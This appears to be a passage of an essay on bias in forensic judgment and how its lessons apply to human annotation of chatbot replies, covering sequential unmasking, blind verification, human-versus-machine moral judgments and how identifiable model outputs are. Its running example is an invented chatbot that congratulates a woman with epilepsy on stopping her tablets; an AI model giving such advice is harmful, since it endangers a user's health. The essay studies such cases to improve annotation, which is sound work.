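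Stewart and Kukucka tested something similar on 149 members of the public, who compared a photograph of a criminal with three faces that facial recognition software had supposedly found. On a seven-point scale, participants rated a face's similarity to the criminal at 4.21 on average when it had a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, and 3.20 when the score was 84. However, they were no more likely to identify the face with the higher score as the criminal. An automatic "Possible medical harm" flag is a similar cue, and these results suggest that it could affect a severity score even where it doesn't affect a yes-or-no verdict.

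### Case managers and sequential unmasking

The simplest protection is to divide the work between two people. A case manager reads the whole file, talks to the police and decides which tests to run. The manager then gives the examiner the evidence and only the facts relevant to the task. The examiner may learn the rest after recording a result. The Commission pointed out that even a laboratory with only two examiners can do this, because each can manage the other's cases. Laboratories can also program their record systems to keep police reports locked until the examiner has finished.

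A case manager can't help when the same information is both necessary and biasing. An examiner has to see the suspect's fingerprint at some point to compare it with the print from the crime scene. But an examiner who has just seen the suspect's clear print may start to find its features in a smudged print from the scene. This is circular reasoning, because the suspect's print has shaped how the examiner reads the evidence that is supposed to implicate the suspect.

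Sequential unmasking controls the order in which an examiner sees the evidence. The examiner first studies the trace alone and writes down what it shows, and only then sees the reference sample. In DNA work, the analyst decides which genetic profiles are present in a mixture before seeing the suspect's profile. Under the original procedure, examiners could still revise their first analysis as much as they liked, provided they documented the changes.

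Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, considered it too permissive to let examiners change their first analysis as long as they document the changes, since documenting a biased change makes it visible but doesn't prevent it. They proposed linear sequential unmasking, which limits what examiners can change after seeing the reference sample. A laboratory might cap the number of changes, or let examiners add features to their first analysis but not delete any. It might also have examiners record their confidence in each part of the first analysis. They could then revise a tentative judgment fairly freely, but changing a confident one would trigger a blind review by a colleague or be forbidden.

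Any such limit involves a trade-off, because an examiner may also notice a mistake after seeing the reference sample. A rule against deletions would preserve that mistake along with the honest first impression. Basing the limit on confidence seems more sensible, since it allows more freedom where the examiner was initially unsure. It also gives the laboratory an early warning if an examiner marks most of a print as doubtful, so that several people can analyze it independently before any of them sees the suspect's print.

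Linear sequential unmasking suits tasks that compare a trace with a reference sample, but a pathologist examining a body has nothing to compare it with. In 2021 Dror and Jeff Kukucka therefore published an expanded version for any kind of forensic work. It ranks information by three properties: biasing power (how strongly it pushes an examiner toward a particular conclusion), objectivity (how little its meaning depends on who interprets it) and relevance (how essential it is to the task). Examiners start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that for a pathologist this means examining the body first.

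Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned the expanded version into a worksheet, on which the user names a piece of information and its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on each property, and describes how to limit any harm it might do. They also published their own ratings, based on earlier studies. Higher ratings are worse on their scales, so they rate subjectivity instead of objectivity and irrelevance instead of relevance.

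| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trace itself | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| The suspect's sample | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Rankings from a fingerprint database | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's decision on the same material | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| A verified alibi | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| A confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The suspect's sample can bias an examiner as much as the alibi can, but the comparison can't be made without the sample. The examiner should therefore see the sample late, and should not see the alibi, which is irrelevant to the comparison, at least until the result is on record.

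Several laboratories have found sequential unmasking practical. The Commission reported that the Netherlands Forensic Institute had adopted it successfully and that the FBI used a similar procedure for fingerprints. Quigley-McBride and colleagues wrote in 2022 that both linear versions had so far been "discussed conceptually", with laboratories left to decide how to put them into practice. The bias experiments support the procedures indirectly. They show that context can change an examiner's conclusion, but they don't test whether sequential unmasking makes conclusions more accurate. A direct test would give examiners prints whose source the researchers know, randomly assign some examiners to use sequential unmasking, and count the errors in each group. Those errors should include missed identifications, because a procedure could reduce false matches just by making examiners more cautious.

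The proposal for linear sequential unmasking was a letter to a journal and included no experiment comparing the different limits. Most of its writers came from the team that invented sequential unmasking or from committees that advised on human error in forensic science, so they weren't neutral judges. Their reasoning is still persuasive, and recording a first impression takes little effort. But laboratories have better evidence that the problem exists than that linear sequential unmasking is the best solution.

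### Blind verification

Many laboratories have a second examiner verify the first one's conclusion. Verification is blind if the second examiner doesn't know what the first concluded. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reports that only one study has measured the effect of verification on firearms examination, where examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases. In that study, the odds of the two examiners disagreeing were five times higher when the second was blind.

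*Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison* found disagreement in 42.3% of blind checks and 12.5% of non-blind ones. The rate of disagreement was about 3.4 times as high in blind checks, and the odds were about five times as high (0.73 compared with 0.14). The effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status than the second, which suggests that second examiners were deferring to their seniors.

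The study used real cases in which nobody knew the right answer, so it can't show whether blind verification catches more errors. Some of the extra disagreement may have come from two competent people reading unclear marks differently. But non-blind verification hides that uncertainty too, and a court that hears two experts agreed will assume the second formed an independent opinion.

Non-blind verification can also let serious errors through. In a 2023 proficiency test, about 280 firearms examiners compared four bullets with samples from a known gun. None of the four had come from that gun. One was easy to rule out because it came from a different type of firearm, but examiners wrongly matched the other three to the gun 19.2% of the time. Error rates on these tests are usually 1% or less. One examiner who made this mistake had asked a colleague to check the result, and the colleague, who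 knew the examiner's conclusion, agreed with it.

Some participants had assumed that at least one of the bullets must match. This is a subtle source cue, because it comes from the task, not the file. Scurich and Albright note that real cases can create the same expectation, as when a submission form reads "Please match these bullets to this gun". It isn't clear how many errors came from this assumption, since the investigators also found that some examiners had misunderstood their laboratory's rules on inconclusive results. But a case manager who removes every irrelevant fact from a file could still bias the examiner through the wording of the request.

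### Does context make examiners more accurate?

Not everyone agrees that examiners should ignore irrelevant information. A confession is usually some evidence of guilt, so an examiner who takes it into account may be right more often. *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (2015) compares this to statisticians' use of biased estimators, which can come closer to the truth on average than unbiased ones. Curley and colleagues found some support for this in an experiment where 195 members of the public watched short security videos and then judged whether a face matched the person in the video. When the face did match, people were more accurate if they had first read a statement saying so.

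Thompson replies that a hint can make the examiner's conclusion less useful to the court, even if the conclusion is more often right. In his model, an examiner judges how similar two prints look and reports an identification if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Prints from the same finger usually look more similar than prints from different fingers, but the two groups overlap, so any threshold produces some errors. An examiner who hears about a confession may lower the threshold without realizing it.

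Thompson fitted this model to data from a large study of fingerprint examiners. At the threshold the examiners appeared to use, an identification was about 500 times as likely for prints from the same finger as for prints from different fingers. Lowering the threshold by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation (measured on prints from different fingers) cut that figure to about 250, and lowering it by about one standard deviation cut it to 39. The figure fell because false identifications, which started out very rare, multiplied quickly, while correct ones were already common and had little room to increase.

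He then added a simplified court that always convicts when both an eyewitness and the examiner identify the suspect, and convicts half the time when the eyewitness identifies the suspect but the examiner is unsure. With thresholds close to the ones examiners appeared to use, this court convicted 62.4% of guilty suspects and 1.6% of innocent ones. With thresholds one standard deviation lower, it convicted 74.4% of the guilty, about a fifth more, and 6.3% of the innocent, nearly four times as many.

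These results don't fully answer the objection. The model lowers the threshold equally for all suspects, whereas reliable context would lower it more often for the guilty. Thompson also found that when 90% of suspects were guilty, the lowest thresholds produced the best results overall, even when he counted a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal. He accepts that examiners might improve outcomes if they could reliably adjust their thresholds to the strength of the case. But he doubts they can, because most of what they know about a case comes from police and prosecutors, who may give an incomplete or slanted account.

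A better reason to keep examiners away from the confession is that the jury will hear it too. If it has influenced the fingerprint result, the jury will count it twice, once as a confession and again as part of seemingly independent scientific evidence. Forensic scientists call this the criminalist's paradox, because knowing about the confession may make the examiner right more often and the court wrong more often. Gebharter and Sikorski give an example in which a fingerprint examiner narrowly favors a match, learns that a DNA test has cleared the suspect, and reports no match. The court now has two results in the suspect's favor and acquits, although the suspect is guilty and the DNA test was wrong. If the examiner had reported the match, the conflicting results might have led the court to ask for more tests.

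The Commission's test doesn't always prevent double-counting. If the suspect's DNA accidentally got into a sample in the laboratory, that is clearly task-relevant, and the analyst should be less confident in a match. But if the defense lawyer also tells the jury about the contamination, the jury may discount a result that the analyst has already discounted. Gebharter and Sikorski suggest that, where a court can't work out what the analyst has already taken into account, experts should use only information that the court won't have, though they admit that this would make some analyses less accurate. Annotation carries a similar risk. If an automatic flag and two annotators all mark a reply as harmful, but both annotators saw the flag first, the team has less evidence than three separate verdicts would provide.

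## When is provenance part of what is being judged?

The forensic test of relevance depends on the examiner's question having one right answer. A fingerprint came from one finger, even if nobody ever learns whose, so the examiner can sensibly ask how probable its visible features would be if the suspect had left it. The equivalent for a label would be the probability of seeing this reply if it is harmful, which nobody can estimate without first deciding which replies are harmful. One annotator may think that a chatbot should question any decision to stop a medicine, and another that it should respect an adult's choice. They will sort the same replies differently, and no later discovery will prove either wrong.

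They will also disagree about which facts matter. The user's age is important to the second annotator, who thinks adults are entitled to make their own choices, but hardly matters to the first. A team therefore has to settle the standard before it can decide which facts are relevant, and it should do so in the rubric.

### A test based on the rubric

An adapted test can start from what the rubric says. A field in an item's record is relevant if the written rubric gives a reason for the label to change when that field changes and the item stays the same. Let R(x, f) be the label that the rubric assigns to item x when the field has the value f. The field is relevant if, for at least one item that annotators are likely to meet, two possible values of the field give different labels:

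R(x, f₁) ≠ R(x, f₂)

A rubric might define a reply as harmful if it encourages someone to stay off a medicine after the chatbot has learned that they have an illness that makes stopping dangerous. The illness is then relevant, because changing it from epilepsy to hay fever would change the label. Changing the developer's name would not, since the rubric gives no reason to treat developers' replies differently.

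The test excludes some information that would help an annotator guess the right label, such as the first annotator's verdict. That verdict is decent evidence of what the label should be, but it doesn't affect whether the reply is harmful.

The test works only if the rubric specifies which fact matters and how it affects the judgment. An instruction to "consider the context" makes every field arguably relevant and leaves each annotator to decide how much each field counts.

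### Three questions about one reply

In the invented medication case, a chatbot congratulated a woman on stopping her tablets. A team could ask at least three questions about that reply, and each needs its own rubric.

"Is this text harmful?" could be about how the words might affect the range of people likely to receive them. "Did this agent act wrongly?" could be about whether the chatbot took reasonable care, given its instructions and what it knew or could look up. "Should this product have said this?" could be about whether the reply was acceptable from a service of this kind, including the parts that the company and the app's operator designed. Under those rubrics, the ten fields sort as follows.

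| Field | Is this text harmful? | Did this agent act wrongly? | Should this product have said this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human or AI author | No | Only if the rubric gives them different duties | Already clear from the question |
| 2. Model and developer | No | No | No |
| 3. User's name, sex and age | No | Age, if the chatbot knew it | Age, if minors have separate rules |
| 4. Epilepsy, from earlier chats | No | Yes, if the chatbot could see those chats | Yes |
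| 5. How the team collected it | No | No | No |
| 6. Automatic flag | No | No | No |
| 7. First annotator's label | No | No | No |
| 8. Wellness app, encouraging tone | Only the audience | Yes | Yes |
| 9. Hospital admission | No | No | No |
| 10. Test arm | No | Only if it changed the chatbot's instructions | No |

Annotators need to know which question they are answering before they can tell whether the woman's epilepsy is relevant. It is irrelevant if they are judging the words in general. If they are judging whether the chatbot acted wrongly, it matters only if the chatbot could see the earlier chats, since no one can be careless about something they had no way of knowing. If they are judging the product, it matters either way, because the company could have built the app to check what users had already told it.

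The hospital admission is irrelevant to all three. If the team wants annotators to know that the tablets mattered, it can tell them about the epilepsy and leave out the seizure. The admission would be essential to a different question, "Did this reply cause harm?", but answering that requires investigating what happened, not just reading the exchange. How the team collected the conversation doesn't affect any of the verdicts either, though an analyst needs to know it to work out how common such replies are.

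### Speakers and roles

The strongest argument for showing provenance is that the same words can mean different things from different people. A slur that would be an insult from an outsider can be a greeting from a friend. Crowd workers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect. If the rubric asks what the speaker meant, facts about the speaker can be part of what is being judged.

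A team can often supply the context without identifying anyone. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) asked native speakers of six languages to label just under 3,000 Reddit comments. Annotators saw the original post and a chain of replies, but a colored box covered each user name. They were asked, among other things, whether a comment targeted its author, another person in the conversation or somebody else, which isn't always clear from the comment alone. The thread helps annotators decide, while a user name might only reveal someone's sex or nationality. But a name is occasionally the only sign that a speaker belongs to the group under discussion.

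The researchers had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out threads likely to be toxic, and they told it in the prompt that each comment began with its author's name. If those were real user names, the model chose the threads from input that included a source cue the annotators never saw.

The speaker's role also matters because it carries duties. "I'm proud of you for listening to your body" is kind, if unwise, from a friend who knows nothing about the tablets, but it could be negligent from the neurologist who prescribed them. Annotators using a rubric on wrongdoing can have reason to treat the two differently, since the neurologist has accepted responsibility for the woman's treatment. A chatbot's duties to her are less settled, and researchers have studied whether people expect the same of a machine as of a person.

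### Different norms for humans and machines

Much of this research goes back to a 2015 study by Bertram Malle and colleagues about a runaway mine train. Four miners on board will die unless somebody diverts the train onto a side rail, where it will kill one other miner. In the early findings described in the review *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, people thought it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice the one miner. They blamed a human considerably more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot almost as much for doing nothing as for acting.

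The difference in blame has held up better than the difference in what people consider permissible. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz) found the difference in blame again in three studies, this time with robots blamed more for doing nothing than for acting. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz) reports parallel patterns of blame in the United States and Japan. In the national security dilemma used in *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz), people applied the same norms to artificial agents and humans and differed only in how much they blamed each. Malle and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 after thirteen studies.

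Other dilemmas produce different results. In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, which reports eight experiments with 3,752 people and a web survey of about 19,000, participants rated robots more favorably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. That is hard to reconcile with a general expectation that machines should save as many lives as possible. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blame depended on whether an agent had broken a norm, not on whether it was a human or a machine. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes the evidence on blame as mixed and strongly dependent on context, which seems right.

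This suggests separating wrongness from blame in annotation. These studies offer only weak evidence that people hold machines to a separate standard when judging whether a reply was wrong. How much they blame the chatbot may also depend on who else appears in the record. In Meier and colleagues' third study, more blame for one agent was associated with less blame for the other. An annotator who learns that the app's operator asked for an encouraging tone might therefore blame the chatbot less, even if the reply was just as bad.

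A small change of wording can also change what people think they are judging. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave the mine train to 1,002 American adults, each of whom judged one of four versions:

| Who is being judged | May divert the train | Should divert the train |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that the company's engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
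| The engineers, for programming the robot to do it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman's and the robot's actions equally permissible, but with about 250 people per version, the data can't rule out a true gap of up to eight points in either direction. Mentioning the engineers lowered approval of the robot by nine or ten points on both questions (p = .029 and p = .008), although people learned almost nothing new about this robot from the mention, since engineers program every robot.

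Chen and Xie suggest that the mention of engineers turned a single emergency decision into a policy, and that people are warier of making it a rule to sacrifice someone. Or the mention may have reminded people that they didn't want a machine making such decisions at all. The written explanations give some support to the second idea. Of the people judging the robot, 7.6% objected that robots aren't moral agents, and this rose to 12.4% when the description mentioned its programmers. But a language model sorted those explanations, and Chen and Xie treat the result as tentative.

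"Did this agent act wrongly?" and "Should this product have said this?" can get different answers about the same reply, and a passing reference to the developer may be enough to make an annotator answer one question instead of the other. Guidelines should specify which question annotators should answer and describe the chatbot in the same words for every item.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from members of the public reading about hypothetical emergencies, so it can't show how trained annotators would judge a chatbot's advice. It also can't establish what a rubric should require, because most people might hold machines to a different standard and be wrong to do so.

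### Telling a norm from a prejudice

A different norm rests on a reason that should apply to anyone in the same position. A rubric might be stricter with chatbots because they can't examine the user, but a pharmacist who answers anonymous messages can't either. To check whether annotators are applying that norm, a team could separately vary whether they are told the adviser was a pharmacist or a chatbot, and whether they are told the adviser could see the woman's medical records. If the labels depend on access to the records, whoever the adviser is, the annotators are following the reason. If the annotators are harsher on the chatbot even when it had the same access as the pharmacist, they have either another reason or a prejudice, and the team can ask them to explain their labels.

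Another clue is whether people judge humans and machines differently only where the reason for doing so applies. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes research in which people accepted a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but not a machine's, even when the circumstances and consequences were the same. Yet people found it acceptable for both human and machine nurses to disobey orders that might violate a patient's autonomy. Someone who disliked machines in general would presumably have objected in both cases, so the pattern looks more like a norm about who may override a patient's wishes. By contrast, the readers who rated fallacious comments as more logical when they thought a human had written them can't have been following a norm, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on its author.

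*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) notes that the difference in blame between humans and robots shrinks when the robot has more human features. A face doesn't change a robot's abilities or obligations. People may take it as a sign that the robot understands more, but that would be a factual mistake about the robot, not a moral standard.

Mistaken beliefs are a third possibility, easily confused with norms and prejudices. Oliveira, Brands and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of artificial intelligence system's aptitude to judge morality and competence*, asked 200 people in three studies to read short written impressions of someone's behavior and estimate how likely it was that an AI had written each one. People generally thought an AI was less likely to have written judgments about morality than judgments about competence, although in the largest study this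 held only for good behavior. The true source didn't explain the pattern, since an AI wrote every impression in the first two studies and a person wrote every one in the third. An annotator with this belief might mark down a chatbot's moral advice as incompetent without holding any special norm for machines. Evidence about how good chatbots' moral advice is could correct the belief, but it wouldn't change a norm.

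People also generalize from one AI to others, according to *The AI Double Standard: Humans Judge All AIs for the Actions of One* (2024). This is sometimes reasonable, because many products run on the same few models. A record of bad advice is a good reason to check a chatbot's replies more often, but not to give a lower mark to a reply that the annotator can read in full.

Some proposed reasons can be tested. For example, a company might argue for a lenient standard on the grounds that nobody takes a chatbot as seriously as a person. Tossell and colleagues' field study gives a little evidence against that. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked with either a human or a robot adviser, then faced a dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians. After their adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, 48% of those with a human adviser and 49% of those with a robot changed their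 answer. Only 21 cadets had the human adviser, so the true difference could easily be 20 points either way.

If the evidence points to a reason for provenance to affect the judgment, and the team accepts that reason, the rubric should state it in terms of what the adviser could see or had promised to do. The team can then give annotators those facts directly. Telling them only that the author was an AI is a poor substitute, because it also brings in their other beliefs about machines.

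### When hiding identity hurt applicants

A French experiment on job applications showed that hiding identity can harm the people it is meant to protect. Employers often discriminate by name. In a 2004 American study, applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more interview invitations than equally qualified applicants with black-sounding names, according to a review by J-PAL, a research center that evaluates social policies. France passed a law in 2006 requiring firms with more than fifty employees to use anonymous CVs, but never issued the regulations to enforce it. In 2009 the state employment agency began a voluntary trial instead.

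*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports the results. The agency invited firms with more than fifty employees in eight of France's hundred departments, and 62% agreed to take part. For each vacancy, an agent chose suitable applicants and, at random, sent the firm either their ordinary CVs or versions without the name, gender, age, address and marital status. The researchers counted applicants as minority candidates if they were immigrants, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighborhood.

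With ordinary CVs, minority candidates' interview rate was 2.4 percentage points below that of other candidates. With anonymous CVs, the gap was about 13 points, and the hiring gap was 3.7 points wider.

The main explanation is that the firms that volunteered weren't typical. According to J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, they already tended to look favorably on minority candidates, and anonymity stopped them from doing so. Anonymity also changed how they read the rest of the CV. Minority candidates in the study more often had gaps in their employment, and firms seem to have overlooked those gaps when they knew who the applicant was. A recruiter who knows that an applicant may have faced discrimination can see a year out of work as bad luck, but an anonymous CV shows the gap without the name and address that might help explain it.

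It isn't clear whether the recruiters were correcting for an unfair disadvantage or just preferred some applicants to others. Correcting for a disadvantage would be a good reason to show identity, but some people would defend a mere preference and others would call it a bias. The experiment shows how anonymity affected interviews and hiring, but not which applicants would have done the job best.

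The result also doesn't show that anonymous CVs harm minority applicants in general. Hiding names should help most at firms that discriminate, but those firms had little reason to volunteer, so a compulsory scheme might have had the opposite effect. The French government nevertheless dropped the policy in 2015, citing costs and practical difficulties as well as the experiment. Even a compulsory scheme would have limits. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* points out that hiding names may only postpone discrimination until the interview.

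An annotation team could make the French agency's mistake by checking each field separately. Suppose it hides the setting, including the operator's request for an encouraging tone, because it worries that annotators will excuse anything said in a wellness app. Annotators will still see the reply's gushing tone, and may now attribute it to the model. A field can be relevant because it changes what another visible fact means, so the team should apply the test to all the facts it plans to show together.

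Teams that volunteer to try blinding may already be more careful about sources than other teams. If so, a trial among them will underestimate what blinding would do elsewhere.

### Who decides what is relevant?

A fair objection is that the adapted test only moves the value judgment to whoever writes the rubric. Deciding whether the woman's epilepsy counts means deciding how much a chatbot owes its users, and choosing between the three questions is equally a value judgment. Chen and Xie likewise describe deciding whose norms an AI system should follow as "a normative choice, not a technical one". A company could even write a rubric that gives its own model the benefit of the doubt, and the developer's name would then pass the test.

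But if the rule is unwritten, each annotator who sees the epilepsy still has to decide whether it counts. Annotators may decide differently without saying so, and their labels won't show which rule they used. If the rule is in the rubric, a doctor or a user can read it and argue that it is wrong, and a rival company can object to a clause that favors the company's own model. The team can also relabel a sample under the critic's rule and count how many verdicts change.

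One disadvantage of a written rule is that it makes everyone's mistakes the same, so averaging the labels won't cancel them out. A rule may also remove disagreement worth keeping. Schouten and colleagues examined apparent disagreements between their annotators and found that many reflected defensible readings of the same comment.

Writing a rule down doesn't make it legitimate either. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* summarizes an argument by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov about three common ways of giving AI systems values: asking large numbers of people, training on human feedback, and training on written principles. They argue that where reasonable people disagree about morality, none of the three is enough to justify a controversial output or give it political legitimacy. The same presumably applies to a rubric. A written rule still has a modest advantage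 over an unstated decision, because people can find the rule, challenge it and change it.

Schouten and colleagues' method makes such changes easier. Their annotators recorded what a comment implied, about whom, and what attitude its author took, rather than applying one definition of toxicity. Separate rules can then translate those answers into the categories of different guidelines. For the medication case, annotators could record whether the reply encouraged the woman to stay off her tablets, whether it asked what they were for and whether it mentioned a doctor. The team could then apply one rule to users with epilepsy and another to everyone else, and revise either rule without asking anyone to read the conversation again. The annotators wouldn't need to know about the epilepsy. They would still need to work without the developer's name, because it could influence even these descriptive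 answers, just as the jurors who watched the protest video disagreed about whether the demonstrators had threatened anyone.

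## Can provenance be hidden from someone who reads the output?

Deleting a model's name from the record doesn't remove the cues in the reply itself. Some are obvious. A chatbot may give its name, mention that it is an AI, or refuse a request in a stock phrase that its regular users recognize. Most cues are subtler and involve length, layout, spelling and words the model uses often.

### How much the text reveals

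Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five models wrote a reply: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. It identified the right model for 97.1% of new replies, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4o used words such as "certainly" and "overall" more often, while Claude used "according to" and "based on" more often and used less bold type. The classifier was about 50% accurate even when it had only the first word or word fragment of a reply.

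Closely related models were harder to tell apart. A classifier identified which of four sizes of Qwen 2.5 had written a reply with 59.8% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Blinding should therefore work better when a team compares two versions of its own model than when it compares its model with a rival's.

The classifier was trained on 10,000 labeled replies from each model. Annotators get no comparable training, so the classifier's accuracy reflects the clues in the text, not whether people notice them.

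### How well do people guess?

People do much worse, at least with short texts. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected verdicts with short justifications on 60 scenarios, most of them moral dilemmas, from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5. They then asked 153 other people whether a human or an AI had written each response, and paid a small bonus for correct guesses. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time; participants were right 64% of the time when the AI responses came from the older version and 71% when they came from the newer one.

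Participants took brevity, typos and the word "I" as signs of a human writer, and they were often right. They also tended to suspect AI when a response talked about saving lives, although neither model was more willing than people to sacrifice one person for several.

People may not think about the source until someone raises it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 286 American adults compared ten pairs of explanations of why an act was wrong. Each pair had one by a student and one by GPT-4. Only seven people (2.5%) suspected that a machine had written any of them. After the researchers told participants that a computer had written one explanation in each pair, between 58% and 82% identified it, depending on the pair. Annotators who label AI outputs usually know that AI is involved, so they are in the same position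 as these participants after they were told.

Professional training doesn't necessarily help readers identify the source. Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, had 43 licensed psychologists and psychotherapists rate answers to readers' letters in a Swedish newspaper, half written by the newspaper's experts and half by a GPT-4 chatbot. The clinicians identified the source correctly 45% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers had made the task harder by telling the chatbot to imitate the column's style and by editing out giveaways such as bullet points.

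Experience with chatbots may matter more. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025) found that people who rarely used language models were poor at spotting AI text but confident in their answers. Five people who often wrote with these models did very well, even when the researchers had paraphrased the text or made it sound more human. However, five is a small sample, and the researchers selected them partly for their high scores. Aharoni and colleagues found no link between accuracy and recent chatbot use, but few of their participants used chatbots much.

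*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) cites evidence that seeing more of the internet's mix of human and AI text doesn't make people better at telling them apart. This needn't conflict with the finding about frequent users, because people who prompt a chatbot know it wrote the reply and can learn how it writes, while people browsing a website rarely find out who wrote the text. Annotators who use chatbots are probably more like the first group, but none of these studies tested professional annotators.

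### Wrong guesses can still bias labels

Garcia and colleagues' participants agreed less with judgments they believed came from an AI, whatever the true source. The clinicians showed a larger difference. On a five-point scale, they gave answers they attributed to experts an average of 3.75 for scientific quality, and answers they attributed to AI 2.93. For emotional empathy, meaning how well the writer shared the reader's feelings, the averages were 4.12 and 2.42. They preferred the answer they believed was the expert's about 94% of the time. Yet when the researchers sorted the ratings by true source, the AI's answers scored slightly higher for emotional empathy (3.45 against 3.05).

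As in peer review, a wrong guess about where a case came from can bias a judgment as much as a right one, so blinding may not have worked even if annotators guess no better than chance. Whether this matters depends on how the team uses the labels.

Suppose annotators rate the helpfulness of 100 replies from a chatbot and 100 from nurses, and take off 0.4 points whenever they suspect a reply came from AI. If they suspect half of each set, both averages fall by 0.2 points and the gap between them doesn't change. If they suspect 70% of the chatbot's replies and 30% of the nurses', the averages fall by 0.28 and 0.12 points, which gives the nurses an unfair advantage of 0.16 points.

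For the errors to cancel, beliefs about provenance must also affect judgments of both sources equally. They may not, even when the guesses are random. Nahar and colleagues' readers, for example, were more lenient toward flawed arguments attributed to a human, but not toward sound ones. If annotators' own beliefs work the same way, a mistaken guess of "human" helps a bad reply more than a good one. The worse source would then gain more from such guesses, and the gap between the two would shrink.

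Canceling doesn't help when a team needs each label to be right, as in incident review, where the team may be judging a single reply. It also doesn't make an absolute rate accurate, such as the share of a model's replies that are harmful.

### Does belief change the rating, or the rating change belief?

In both studies of the believed source of a text, the same people rated the text and guessed who wrote it. A clinician may guess that an AI wrote an answer because it seems cold. The low rating would then have caused the belief, and the rating might not be biased.

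The size of the clinicians' gap suggests that this happened to some extent. Their gap for emotional empathy was 1.70 points, about five times what Festor and colleagues found for nearly the same quality when they assigned the stated source at random. Clinicians may care more than the public about who gives psychological advice, but they also read the two answers to each letter as a pair. If they assumed the weaker answer was the machine's, that would produce a large gap even without prejudice.

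In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) looked for this kind of reverse causation in an earlier poetry experiment. 230 people read five poems by poets such as Shakespeare and Dickinson and five by ChatGPT, and rated each poem before guessing whether a human or an AI had written it. Each extra point on a seven-point quality scale was associated with an 11.5-percentage-point higher chance of guessing "human", after adjusting for differences between readers and between poems. The increase was almost the same for AI poems (11.7) and human poems (11.4).

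Readers who used quality as a clue were misled, because they rated the AI poems higher on average (5.30 against 4.18). Overall, readers guessed the source correctly 47.3% of the time.

Because the ratings came first, the result fits the idea that people call a poem human because they like it, but doesn't prove it. The consent form mentioned authorship, so readers may have formed a suspicion while reading and rated the poem accordingly. Chen and colleagues raise two other possibilities. Something else about a poem, such as a sense of intention, could have raised both the rating and the chance of guessing "human", or people may have wanted their two answers to be consistent.

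Belief can affect ratings too. In the same experiment, the researchers told other readers the poems' supposed author. Those given a poet's name rated the poems 0.81 points higher than those told an AI had written them. Among readers who had to guess, the gap between poems they believed human and poems they believed AI was 0.89 points. Belief could have produced a gap of that size, but the similarity doesn't show that it did. Naming a well-known poet also adds prestige that a guess of "human" doesn't.

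Liking a text doesn't always make people think a human wrote it. Participants in Aharoni and colleagues' study rated GPT-4's explanations as more intelligent and trustworthy than the students', then mostly identified them as the computer's. Perhaps readers expect machines to be good at explaining and bad at poetry.

A team therefore shouldn't ask annotators to guess the source and then subtract the gap between "believed human" and "believed AI" from the labels. Some of that gap may be a real difference in quality, which the correction would erase.

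### Editing the text

Sun, Yin and colleagues tested how well a model can still be identified from its replies after various kinds of editing. They trained a new classifier on each edited version of the five models' replies.

| What the classifier read | Correct model |
|---|---|
| Original replies | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| Words only, in random order | 88.9% |
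| Formatting only | 73.1% |
| Paraphrases by another model | 91.4% |
| Translations into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

Formatting was a strong cue, but removing it barely reduced accuracy because the words alone were enough to identify the source. Matching length also had little effect: telling four smaller models to write one paragraph of at most 100 words lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 93.0%. Paraphrasing and translation left most of the signal, presumably because models differ in what they mention as well as how they phrase it.

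Provenance is easier to hide from people than from a classifier. Franke Föyen and colleagues used light editing and a chatbot that imitated the column, and clinicians did no better than chance at identifying the source of a handful of answers. The same edits might not fool an annotator who reads hundreds of replies. They also might not stop an AI judge from favoring its own model's prose, since it can do that without identifying the author.

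In a more drastic rewrite, Garcia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 shorten the older model's justifications to under 120 characters, use simple language, add occasional spelling mistakes and imitate human examples. Correct guesses about the source fell below 60% in the most personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others, but stayed above chance. People still took typos as a sign of a human writer, although the AI's texts now had about as many. They also still agreed less with responses they believed came from an AI.

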